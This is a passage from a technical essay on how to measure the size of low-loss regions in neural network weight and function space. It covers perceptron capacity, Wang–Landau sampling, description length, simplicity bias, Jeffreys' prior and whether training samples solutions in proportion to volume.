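The average number of solutions suggests that solutions exist up to P = N, but *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) predicted that, for typical patterns, they exist only up to P ≈ 0.83N. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, the average is 2^100, or about 10^30, yet almost every set of patterns has no solution. The average is so high because a few exceptional sets of patterns have an enormous number of solutions.

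This gap does not occur in a variant of the model where the weighted sum must be small in absolute value. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, proved that the number of solutions divided by its average converges to a lognormal distribution, so the average gives the right order of magnitude.

Krauth and Mézard used the physicist Elizabeth Gardner's method, which Mézard (1989) describes in *The space of interactions in neural networks* as finding the fraction of all possible networks that store every pattern. He shows that the calculation can start from different base measures, with weights that are each −1 or 1, lie anywhere in a cube, or lie on a sphere where their squares add up to N. *Capacity of neural networks with discrete synaptic couplings* treats the grids in between, with weights ±1/L, ±2/L and so on up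 to ±1, which approach the cube as L grows.

On the sphere, solutions exist up to P = 2N. For typical patterns at P = N, the solutions therefore fill a region of positive volume on the sphere, but that region contains none of the 2^N settings whose weights are all −1 or 1. This target is the reverse of the hyperbola, which had zero area but a positive count on most of the grids in the table.

Krauth and Mézard also estimated the limit from volume alone. All 2^N binary settings lie on the sphere. If the solutions fill a fraction f of its surface, they should include about f × 2^N binary settings, so the last one should disappear when f falls to about 2^(−N). By Gardner's formula, this happens at P ≈ 0.85N, close to the 0.83N from the full calculation. Krauth and Mézard attributed the small difference to the shape of the solution region, which is not completely random.

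The region is still broad when the last binary setting in it disappears. Two typical points in the region have an overlap of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The binary solutions are also still far apart just before they disappear. Krauth and Mézard's overlap of 0.56 means that two typical binary solutions differ in about 22% of their weights. With real-valued weights, the distance between solutions shrinks to zero as the solutions disappear.

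The 1989 prediction rested on the replica method, a physics technique that is not rigorous in general, and a proof took more than three decades. Ding and Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that solutions exist below the predicted threshold, and Brice Huang proved in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) that they don't exist above it. Each proof assumed a numerical condition about an explicit function. Shmalo verified both conditions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) using interval arithmetic, which rigorously bounds every rounding error. The threshold lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 patterns per weight.

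Even a correct count can consist mostly of solutions that nobody finds. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports that typical solutions are isolated from one another, no matter how many values each weight can take. Isolated solutions are very hard to find, and the efficient algorithms that succeed find atypical solutions that have others nearby.

### Wang–Landau sampling

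Formulas like these need random data. For real data, one could in principle test every setting, but a network with only 100 binary weights has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, which would take more than 10^13 years to test at one per nanosecond. Drawing settings at random doesn't help either, because those with few errors hardly ever turn up.

Wang–Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics, gets around this by steering a random walk towards error levels it has rarely visited. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) used it in *Density of states in neural networks* to estimate the number of settings at every level of training error. Let S(E) be the current estimate of the natural logarithm of the number of settings with E errors.

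1. Set S(E) to 0 for every E, start a histogram of visits at zero, and choose an increment F, initially 1.
2. From the current setting, with E errors, propose a new one by flipping some of the weights, and count its errors, E′.
3. Move to the new setting with probability min(1, e^(S(E) − S(E′))). Otherwise stay put.
4. Add F to S, and 1 to the histogram, at the error level where the walk now stands.
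5. When the histogram is roughly flat, halve F, clear the histogram and carry on. Stop when F is tiny.

If one error level contains 1,000 settings and another contains just one, an unguided walk would spend about 1,000 times as long at the first. Step 4 raises S wherever the walk spends time, and step 3 then makes the walk less likely to return there. Once S is correct, these effects balance and the walk visits every level equally often, so a flat histogram is the signal to refine the estimate. The method leaves one overall constant undetermined, which Mele and colleagues fixed by requiring the counts to add up to 2^N.

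For two classes, they found that a perceptron's counts are symmetric around 50% error, because flipping the sign of every weight reverses every output and so turns a setting with E errors on P examples into one with P − E errors. On random inputs labelled by another perceptron, the counts followed a bell curve that peaked at 50%. On images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, they fell almost linearly on either side of the peak. With more than two classes, the symmetry disappeared and the peak moved to the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% for ten classes.

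Making the task easier produced the most striking change. Mele and colleagues drew 60 points from two clusters, centred on opposite sides of the origin, and classified them with a perceptron of 41 weights. When the clusters were close together, most settings got about half the points wrong. When they were far apart, the peak split in two and moved to the ends of the range, so most settings got either every point right or every point wrong. Low-loss settings were then common even as a share of all settings. Reversing some of the labels moved the peaks back towards the middle.

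Pakman and colleagues have since used the method to study generalization in networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights. To make the task manageable, they covered only the settings with at most five training errors. Their results therefore show how the number of settings at each of these error counts compares with the others, but not what share of all settings each makes up.

### From counts to description length

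A count also determines how much information it takes to specify a solution. Suppose M of T possible settings are good enough, and a sender and receiver share the same randomly ordered list of all T. The first good setting will typically be around position T/M, so the sender can identify it with about log₂(T/M) bits, which is Yudkowsky's score for the target.

Urdshals and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous weights. They use a two-part code, in which the sender first describes a probability distribution and then sends the data in a code based on it. More probable outcomes get shorter codewords, so the second part is shorter when the distribution fits the data better. A network with given weights defines one distribution. No code can give every real number its own codeword, so the sender and receiver agree in advance on a finite list of distributions. They choose the list so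 that every distribution the network can produce is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from one on the list.

A distribution on the list gets a codeword of length

log (volume of weight space / V(ε)),

where V(ε) is the volume of the weights whose distributions lie within ε of it. Distributions that fill more of weight space are therefore cheaper to name. Since V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, naming a distribution costs about λ log(1/ε). Using a slightly wrong distribution for n data points (n counts data here, not weights) costs up to about nε more. A finer list raises the first cost and lowers the second, and the best compromise is an ε proportional to 1/n. The total excess, compared with a code based on the true distribution, is then

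λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded, where m is the multiplicity. For a million data points, a two-weight model with λ = 1/2 costs about 10 bits to leading order, and one with λ = 1 costs 20. The theorem assumes independent data and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

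The amount of data also affects which solution gives the shorter message. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 100 but a loss lower by 0.01 nats per data point. With 10,000 data points, the second solution saves 100 nats on the data but takes about 830 more to describe. With a million, it saves 10,000 nats and takes about 1,240 more to describe. The second solution fills less volume, but it gives the shorter message once there are more than about 100,000 data points.

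### How coarsely can a language model be stored?

In practice, people compress networks by quantization, which means rounding the weights to a coarser grid. Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument that connects this to λ. A grid with spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume h^N. If a cell may have at most the volume of the tolerance band, h^N can be no larger than about ε^λ, and the number of bits per weight has to be about

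(λ/N) log₂(1/ε).

This comparison of volumes does not check that a cell fits inside the band. In the two-weight example, λ/N is 1/4, so at ε = 0.0001 the formula allows a spacing of 0.1. The band near (1, 1) is only about 0.014 wide at that ε, so rounding a solution's weights to the nearest tenth can easily move it outside. The formula is better suited to searching for a grid point inside the band than to rounding each weight separately.

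Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on the Pythia language models, which have from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints saved during training. They limited the weights to a range from −r to r, rounded them to an evenly spaced grid, and chose r to keep the loss as low as possible. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5. They also estimated λ by sampling weights near the trained ones.

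Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training, with R² of at least 0.98 for each model after some checkpoints were excluded. Results for tolerances other than 0.5 were similar. With r set to the largest weight instead of optimized, the required grid still became finer as λ rose, but the fits were worse. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but looser pattern, which levelled off late in training for the largest model.

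These results support a link between λ and compressibility more than they support the formula itself. In the formula, the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, is linear in λ, but the straight lines are for the number of intervals. λ and the number of intervals also both tend to rise during training, so some of their correlation across checkpoints could come from that shared trend. The absolute values fit the formula badly. The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves describe as unrealistic for such large networks. With ε = 0.5 and 14 million weights, the formula would then give less than 0.0001 bits per weight. The formula describes the limit of small ε and leaves out a constant, so it was unlikely to give the right number at such a large tolerance.

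### More bits than the file contains

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that specifying the behaviour of Pythia 31M takes about 39 bits per weight, yet a computer stores each weight in only 16 or 32 bits. A file that specifies the network exactly therefore takes fewer bits than their estimate for specifying it approximately.

The two numbers are consistent because they use different measures. A 16-bit format uses 16 bits for every weight, whatever its value. Under a Gaussian, the number of bits depends on how probable the value is. Scherlis and Belrose's formula for description length includes a term that rises with the squared distance of the weights from the origin, measured in units of their initial spread σ. This term adds about 0.72 bits for a weight of size σ and 18 bits for a weight of size 5σ.

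In the usual 16-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers near σ are between σ/2048 and σ/1024 apart, and the probability that a Gaussian draw lands in a given interval of that width corresponds to 12 or 13 bits. Near 5σ the intervals are wider but much less probable, and the figure is 27 or 28 bits. Suppose the network would behave almost identically wherever each weight lay within its interval. If the weights had stayed close to their initial size, the true figure would then be around 13 bits per weight rather than 39. Growth in the weights during training could account for a large part of the difference.

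The estimator tends to miss long, flat directions, which could account for the rest. The region's effective radius would have to be about 6 million times the estimate to bring the bit count down to 16 without any contribution from the distance term.

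## Measuring functions instead of weights

When we count storable settings, we treat two networks as different even if they behave identically. A network's users see only its outputs, so we could instead ask what share of the possible functions fits the training data.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each weight setting to the function it computes. In the two-weight example, it takes (a, b) to the slope c = ab. The functions form a line, with one point for each slope, and the whole zero-loss hyperbola goes to the point c = 1. We need a measure on functions to assign a size to this point and the slopes around it. The measure could treat all functions alike, or it could depend on how often random weights produce each function or on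 how easily we can use data to tell functions apart.

### Giving every function the same size

Treating all functions alike is easiest when there are finitely many. Suppose the input is seven binary digits and the output is 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns an output to each, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If the training data give the labels of 64 inputs, a function that fits them can take either value on each of the other 64. So 2^64 functions fit the data, a fraction 2^−64 of the total, or about 5 × 10^−20. Yudkowsky's score is 64 bits, one for each label. If we tolerate up to three errors, the fraction rises to about 2 × 10^−15.

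This calculation doesn't involve a network, so the architecture doesn't affect the result. The labels don't affect it either, so the target is exactly the same size whether the 64 labels are all zeros or come from coin flips.

This measure also makes learning impossible. For any input outside the training data, half of the functions that fit give the output 1 and half give 0. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) compared real networks with an "unbiased learner" that picks at random among the functions that fit 64 labels. On the other 64 inputs, the unbiased learner did no better than chance, whereas the networks did much better when the target function was simple. The networks cannot have this advantage for every target function, because a "no free lunch" theorem shows that all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs when we average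 over all target functions.

### Why continuous functions have no counterpart of volume

Most networks map real inputs to real outputs. The obvious uniform measure on such functions would resemble Lebesgue measure in that moving a set would not change its size and every ball would have a finite, positive size. No measure on a typical infinite-dimensional space of functions has both properties.

To see why, consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1, and define the distance between two functions as the square root of their average squared difference. The functions √2 sin(πx), √2 sin(2πx), √2 sin(3πx), … are all at distance 1 from the zero function and √2 (about 1.41) from one another. Draw a ball of radius ½ around each. These balls don't overlap, because their centres are more than 1 apart, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 3/2 around the zero function. If the small balls all have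 the same positive size, the larger ball has infinite size. If the small balls all have size zero, so does the whole space, because countably many balls of radius ½ are enough to cover it. The argument fails in n dimensions because there are only n perpendicular directions.

We can avoid the problem by recording a function's values at only m chosen inputs, which turns each function into a point in m-dimensional space. We can use ordinary volume there, but it has the same difficulties as in weight space, and the answer also depends on which inputs we choose. Alternatively, we can accept a non-uniform measure, such as the one given by a network's initialization distribution.

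### Letting random weights choose the function

If we draw weights at random and record the function that the network computes, we get a probability distribution over functions. It is the pushforward of the initialization distribution through the parameter-function map. The probability of a function f is

P(f) = probability that random weights compute f.

The functions that fit the training data have the same total probability under the pushforward as the weights that fit it have under the initialization distribution. The same is true of any target that depends only on the network's outputs. The pushforward also breaks this probability down by function, which shows why some targets are larger than others.

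For a single unit with two binary inputs, the share of parameter space that computes each function can be calculated exactly. The unit has two weights and a bias, and it outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive. Suppose all three parameters are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, so that parameter space is a cube of volume 8. To compute AND, the bias must equal −u for some positive u, and each weight must be less than u while their sum is greater than u. For a given u, these weights fill an area of u²/2. Integrating from u = 0 to u = 1 gives a volume of 1/6, so AND takes up 1/48 of the cube. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated the shares of AND, OR and the constant 1, and the same method gives the rest.

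| Function | Uniform over functions | Uniform over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0, constant 1 | 3/48 each | 13/48 each |
| AND, NAND | 3/48 each | 1/48 each |
| XOR, XNOR | 3/48 each | 0 |
| Each of the other ten | 3/48 | 2/48 |

When the unit is trained on every input except (1, 1), two functions fit the labels. If all three labels are 0, these are the constant 0 and AND, which together have a share of 14/48, or 29%, under random weights and 12.5% under the uniform measure. If the label is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for the other two inputs, the functions are OR and XOR, which together have a share of 4.2% under random weights and 12.5% under the uniform measure.

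Under any probability measure, the sizes of the eight possible labellings of those inputs add up to 1, so their average is 1/8. In the seven-input case, the average over all labellings of 64 input points is always 2^−64. Changing the measure can make some labellings larger only by making others smaller.

### A range of 39 orders of magnitude

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated these probabilities for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. They checked that it can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions. They then drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a Zipf law, in which the function of rank r has probability

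P = 1/(r ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(89r).

If the law holds for every function, the most common has a probability of about 1% and the least common about 3 × 10^−41. The often-quoted range of about 39 orders of magnitude comes from these two figures. Most of that range is extrapolated, since 10 billion draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude. A function that appears once in a sample of N gets an estimated probability of 1/N even if its true probability is far lower, so Valle Pérez and colleagues usually left such functions out of their plots.

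Taken at face value, the law makes the most common function about 4 × 10^36 times as likely as under the uniform measure. About 99% of functions become less likely, but by a factor of at most 89.

The common functions are simple ones. The standard definition of simplicity in this work is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Nobody can compute it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel–Ziv compression. They wrote a function's 128 outputs as a string, counted the distinct "words" that the compression method needed to build it, and multiplied the count by log₂ 128 = 7. A string of repeated patterns needs few words. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity K(f), in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

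P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on the function. The argument for the bound requires a map that is itself simple and takes many inputs to the same output, among other conditions. It gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a particular network favours simple functions.

### Probabilities for real images

Direct sampling is infeasible for a training set of thousands of images, so Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on a theorem about very wide networks. With random weights, the outputs of such a network on any fixed list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances depend on the architecture and the spread of the weights. They numerically approximated the probability of a labelling, which is the probability that every output falls on the correct side of zero. For ten MNIST images, where direct sampling is possible, the labelling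 frequencies from 10 million random networks agreed closely with those from the Gaussian distribution.

They used these probabilities to bound the error on new data. Suppose that we choose at random among the functions that fit all m training labels, in proportion to P(f). If random weights fit the labels with probability P, the expected error e satisfies

−ln(1 − e) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)

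with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data. Under the uniform measure, P = 2^−m, and the right-hand side is more than ln 2. The bound then allows an error above 50%, which is worse than guessing.

Valle Pérez and colleagues divided each data set into two classes and trained on 10,000 images. Their bound depends on P, so we can estimate P from the bounds they published.

| Data and network | Bound on the error | Probability of the training labels |
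|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 13.4% | about 10^−620 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 16.9% | about 10^−800 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 48.5% | about 10^−2880 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 51.8% | about 10^−3160 |
| Any labels, uniform measure | above 50% | 10^−3010 |

For the handwritten digits, the target is more than 2,000 orders of magnitude larger than under the uniform measure. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, it is smaller than under the uniform measure, even though the labels describe real photographs. The bias that helps with digits apparently suits this task poorly. When the researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones, the probabilities fell by many more orders of magnitude.

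The results also depend on the spread of the random weights. Networks that had just reached 100% training accuracy had weight variances about ten times smaller than those used for the table. With these smaller variances, all the bounds rose above 50%, even for clean labels, and the real labels were at most about as likely under random weights as under the uniform measure.

Pakman and colleagues use a "guess and check" procedure, which draws random weights until a network fits the data, to explain how a large target helps learning. If a random draw gives the true function with probability p, the procedure needs at most about 1/p draws on average. This is roughly like choosing from a list of 1/p functions, so the number of examples needed grows with log(1/p), however many functions the network can compute.

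### How probabilities fall with complexity

Mingard and colleagues wanted to vary the preference for simple functions while keeping the rest of the network the same. Changing the spread of the weights barely affects this preference in ReLU networks, so they used networks with ten layers of tanh units. They drew 100 million weight settings from Gaussians with standard deviations σ_w between 1 and 8.

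At σ_w = 1, the probability P(f) that a random network computes a function f fell roughly as 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. By contrast, a function drawn from the uniform measure is almost certain to have close to the maximum complexity.

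An idealized version shows how much this changes the size of a target. Suppose that exactly 2^K functions have complexity K, for K from 0 to 127, and that each level has a total probability of 1/128. A function of complexity K then has probability 2^(−K−7), compared with 2^−128 under the uniform measure. A function with K = 20 is 2^101 (about 10^30) times as likely as under the uniform measure. Functions with K above 121, which are more than 98% of the total, are less likely. If a function with K = 20 generates the training labels, a function drawn from this measure fits 64 of them with probability at least 2^−27, because the generating function alone has that probability. Under the uniform measure, the probability of fitting them is 2^−64.

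We can also translate these sizes into predictions. Suppose we predict a function's 128 outputs one at a time, each time averaging over the functions that fit the outputs seen so far, weighted by P(f). If we score each prediction by minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct output, the total is exactly −log₂ P(f) bits. Under the uniform measure, the total is always 128 bits, the same as giving each output probability 1/2. For a function of probability 2^−27, it is 27 bits, so most of the predictions must be confident and correct. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves more generally that a weighted mixture of predictors loses at most −log w more than any member with weight w.

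At σ_w = 8 the network is in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs tend to grow from layer to layer. It still favours simple functions, and Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. That gives each a probability of about 3 × 10^−14, too low to observe in 100 million draws, so this figure is also an extrapolation. But as complexity increases, the probability of each function now falls more slowly than the number of functions grows. Random weights therefore mostly produce complex functions, even though a simple function can be far more likely than any particular complex one.

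The difference also affected trained networks. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on them. Networks that started at σ_w = 8 generalized much worse on simple targets than those that started at σ_w = 1, and both did badly on very complex targets. In another test, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the unbiased learner's errors but hardly affected the networks with σ_w = 1, which could have computed the additional functions but seldom did.

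On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger σ_w again gave worse results on new images. These experiments don't establish that training samples functions in proportion to P(f). Mingard and other colleagues presented evidence for that claim in 2021.

### Simplicity depends on the architecture

The preference for simple functions is a property of particular network designs. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to many kinds of network and evaluated each network on a grid of points. For networks with two inputs, the outputs form a greyscale image. They measured an image's complexity by its average frequency in a Fourier decomposition, the average order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures were closely correlated.

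Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. The number of units per layer had no effect, so adding weights can greatly enlarge weight space without changing the typical function.

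Teney and colleagues also built a network that isn't biased toward any frequency. Its parameters are the strengths and phases of a fixed set of waves. With random settings, its outputs look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they call it practically useless because it doesn't generalize. It resembles the unbiased learner on Boolean functions, except that its functions are continuous.

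A bias toward simple functions doesn't help if the true function is complicated. On classification tasks based on modular arithmetic, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples when the pattern changed rapidly from one number to the next. Some networks with other activations solved these harder tasks once the scale of their signals was tuned. Others failed at every scale, so matching the target's complexity isn't enough for a network to generalize.

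The same components affect language models. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, fresh random weights 1,000 times and generated 100 tokens each time. The sequences were fairly compressible on average. Replacing the standard activation with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. In the experiments on small random networks described earlier, EleutherAI tried to reproduce Teney and colleagues' findings using local volume as the measure of complexity, but failed. Unlike local volume, P(f) adds up every region of weight space that computes f.

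Recent work describes some networks that favour complex functions and others that favour simple ones. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a paper on parity functions, describes a 2025 design that uses special activations to make networks favour complex functions. It also cites a 2026 finding that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, favour simplicity so strongly that researchers can construct noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that choosing the smallest possible weights strongly favours functions with short programs. That result concerns the size of the smallest weights that can compute a function, and a function could have small weights without filling much of weight space.

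### Sizing functions by how well data can tell them apart

Statisticians have another way to measure functions, in which two settings count as far apart only if data can distinguish them. Suppose that the correct answer in the two-weight example comes with random error, so that the observed y at x = 1 is ab plus a standard Gaussian. If two settings have products c and c′, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is (c − c′)²/2. A small step (v₁, v₂) in the weights changes the product by about bv₁ + av₂, so it changes the predictions by a divergence of about ½(bv₁ + av₂)². We can write this as half of vᵀIv, where

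I = [ b²  ab ; ab  a² ]

is the Fisher information matrix, with the semicolon separating its two rows. It describes how quickly the predictions change in each direction.

Jeffreys' prior uses the volume element √(det G) from the discussion of coordinates as its density, with the Fisher matrix as the metric G. Regions where the predictions change quickly therefore have more volume, and a region's volume is the same in any coordinates.

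Here the determinant is b²a² − (ab)² = 0. The matrix has rank 1 everywhere except the origin, because a step along the hyperbola through the current point doesn't change the predictions. The Jeffreys density is therefore zero everywhere, and we can't normalize it into a probability distribution. The density is also zero everywhere for any ReLU network, because rescaling its weights can leave the function unchanged. If a network has more weights than training examples and one output per example, the determinant is zero for another reason: the Fisher matrix for those examples has rank at most d, the number of examples.

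In the two-weight example, we can solve the problem by measuring the product c = ab directly. The Fisher information for c is 1 everywhere, so Jeffreys' prior is uniform over c. Since c can be any real number, we again have to choose a range. If both weights lie between −2 and 2, their product lies between −4 and 4. At ε = 0.01, the tolerance band runs from c = 0.9 to c = 1.1, which is 0.2 out of 8, or 2.5% of the range. Under the pushforward of uniform weights in the same box, the band has probability 3.5%, which is the share of the box's area where ab falls within the band.

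The two percentages differ because small products are more common than large ones. If the weights are uniform between −2 and 2, the density of c is

ln(4/|c|)/8,

compared with a constant 1/8 for the uniform measure. The difference is much larger for some other labels.

| Training label | Band's share, uniform over c | Band's share, uniform over weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
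| 3 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Even for this tiny network, a measure on weights puts more volume near some functions than others, and the most near the constant function f(x) = 0. How fast the band shrinks when the label is 0 also depends on the measure. Measuring c directly removes the logarithmic factor that comes from the crossing of the two axes. For Graziani's network with output ba²x and a target of 0, a uniform measure on the slope raises the learning coefficient from 1/4 to 1/2, the same as for every other target. These features of the low-loss volume come from the map between weights and functions, so a measure on functions alone cannot capture them.

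Jeffreys' prior doesn't always need an arbitrary range. Suppose the same network is a classifier that gives the positive class probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−c)), where c is still the product. The Fisher information for c is p(1 − p), and the density √(p(1 − p)) integrates to π over the whole line. A cross-entropy loss of at most 0.01 requires c to be at least 4.6. This interval is infinitely long but has only 6.4% of the prior's total, because the predictions for large values of c, such as 10 and 20, are almost identical.

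### Why a compression theory rejects uniformity

Urdshals and colleagues could have used this kind of measure in their theory of description length. Classical versions of the theory assume that different weights always give different distributions and that the Fisher matrix has a non-zero determinant everywhere. Under these assumptions, Jeffreys' prior spreads probability evenly over the distributions, but neither assumption holds for neural networks.

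A second reason Urdshals and colleagues avoid uniformity is that they want codeword lengths to reflect the fact that some functions need less precise weights than others. In the two-weight example with the box from −2 to 2, a codeword based on weight volume takes about 3 bits for the band around c = 0 and 7 bits for the band around c = 3. Under the uniform measure on c, both take 5.3 bits, so the information about precision is lost.

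Their choice makes sense for measuring how compressible a network is. It would be a poor way to measure how surprising a behaviour is independently of the network, because the same functions could have different sizes in a redesigned network. Jeffreys' prior avoids this dependence, but it requires a model of the noise and a choice of inputs. If the size of the noise in our example grew in proportion to |c|, the Fisher information would be proportional to 1/c², and the prior would be uniform in ln |c| instead of c.

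### "Uniform" over which description?

A uniform measure on functions depends on how we describe the functions. If we label each function in the two-weight example by q = c³ instead of c, the range from −4 to 4 becomes −64 to 64, and the band runs from 0.729 to 1.331. A uniform measure on q gives the band 0.47% instead of 2.5%. Jeffreys' prior still gives 2.5%, because its density adjusts to the new label. Teney and colleagues compare the choice of description to drawing random points in a disc. If we draw the angle and the distance from the centre uniformly, half of the points land within half the radius, although that region has a quarter of the area.

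Finite sets of functions have the same problem. One even-handed way to choose a Boolean function on seven inputs is to make all functions equally likely. Another is to choose how many of its 128 outputs are 1, with every number from 0 to 128 equally likely, and then choose among the functions with that many, again with each equally likely. Neither rule depends on a network or its weights, but they give different probabilities of matching 64 training labels. If the labels are all 0, the probability is 2^−64 under the first rule and 1/65 under the second. If half are 0 and half are 1, the probability is still 2^−64 under the first rule, but about 8 × 10^−21 under the second, which is roughly a sixth as large.

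A function's measured complexity also depends on how the function is described. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their Lempel–Ziv measure changes with the order in which they list the inputs, which is not a feature of the function, though they found the effect negligible for simple orderings. The measure also misses some kinds of regularity. It would assign high complexity to the digits of π, although a short program can produce them. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* objects to describing the results in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, since networks may be biased towards only some of the functions that have short programs. XOR, for example, has a very short program but has probability zero in the single-unit example.

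Any probability distribution P over functions defines a code in which f has length −log₂ P(f), so the likely functions are automatically the simple ones in that code. Simplicity bias is therefore informative only when researchers measure simplicity independently of P, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did. Sterkenburg points out that any prior expresses assumptions about the world that suit some circumstances and fail in others. Using the uniform measure on Boolean functions, for example, means assuming that the labels we have seen tell us nothing about the rest.

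## Whether any measure predicts which solutions training finds

If training reached each group of low-loss weights with a probability proportional to the group's size under one particular measure, that would be a reason to treat that measure as special. The volume hypothesis is a similar idea, that networks generalize well because good solutions occupy a large volume. Random weights predict the results of training quite well in some experiments, but in others trained networks are much better than typical networks that fit the same data.

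### Strong and weak versions

Scherlis and Belrose state a strong version of the hypothesis, in which training draws its final weights from a Bayesian posterior. The posterior density at each point w is the initialization density times e^(−L(w)), where L is the loss, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. Training runs would then end in two regions with the same loss in proportion to the regions' initial probabilities.

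Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more realistic that training is fair between different neighbourhoods of weight space but may favour some points over others within each one. They also propose a version that tolerates some unfairness. Let A and B be two low-loss regions, μ₀ the initialization distribution, and f(w) the factor by which training has raised the probability density at w. Then

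P(A)/P(B) = [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] × [average of f over A / average of f over B].

The first factor compares the sizes of the regions, and the second compares how strongly training favours individual points in each. Suppose A is 10^50 times as large as B, but training favours points in B by a factor of 10^20. Training is still 10^30 times as likely to end in A as in B. This version of the hypothesis is only that the size factor outweighs the other.

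Pakman and colleagues use the name for the claim that, among all weights with zero training error, those that generalize well fill a large volume. This claim doesn't mention training, so it could be true even if training were much more likely to find solutions in some regions than in others of equal volume.

### Unfair sampling in a quadratic bowl

Suppose the loss near a minimum is L(x, y) = ½(x² + 4y²), which is four times as curved along y as along x. Under gradient flow, x shrinks like e^(−t) and y like e^(−4t). If both start as standard Gaussians, their standard deviations at t = 2 are 0.135 and 0.00034, so the distribution of weights is about 400 times as long as it is wide, while for the Bayesian posterior the ratio is only 1.6. Scherlis and Belrose use this kind of quadratic loss to argue that the strong hypothesis fails on small scales.

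Real training is noisier than gradient flow because stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) relates SGD to a process that samples from the posterior, but the two match only if the noise is equally strong everywhere and in all directions. In practice, the noise is stronger in steep directions.

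In the bowl, noise of strength 2T in a direction with curvature h eventually gives the weights a variance of T/h in that direction. With T = 0.01, the standard deviations are 0.1 along x and 0.05 along y, so the weights form an elongated cloud that matches a density proportional to e^(−L/T). If the noise instead grows in proportion to the curvature, the variance is T in both directions and the cloud is round. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses the distribution that SGD with a constant step size settles into around an optimum. Suitable settings can make that distribution approximate the posterior, but people don't choose settings for this purpose in ordinary training.

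In the two-weight example, the initialization distribution doesn't predict where on the hyperbola training ends, even without noise. Suppose we draw both weights from a standard Gaussian repeatedly until they land in a very thin band around the hyperbola. In 44% of these solutions, one weight is more than twice as large as the other in absolute value. If we instead start gradient flow from the same Gaussian, only 29% of the solutions are that unbalanced. With an initial standard deviation of 0.1, the two weights typically differ by about 10% after repeated drawing and by about 1% after gradient flow. But the network computes the same function at every point on the hyperbola, so the difference doesn't affect its behaviour.

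### How often training finds each function

A fairer test compares functions instead of weights. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They defined the network's function as the labels it gave to 100 other images, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

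They trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the Gaussian distribution that describes very wide networks with random weights, conditioned on the training labels.

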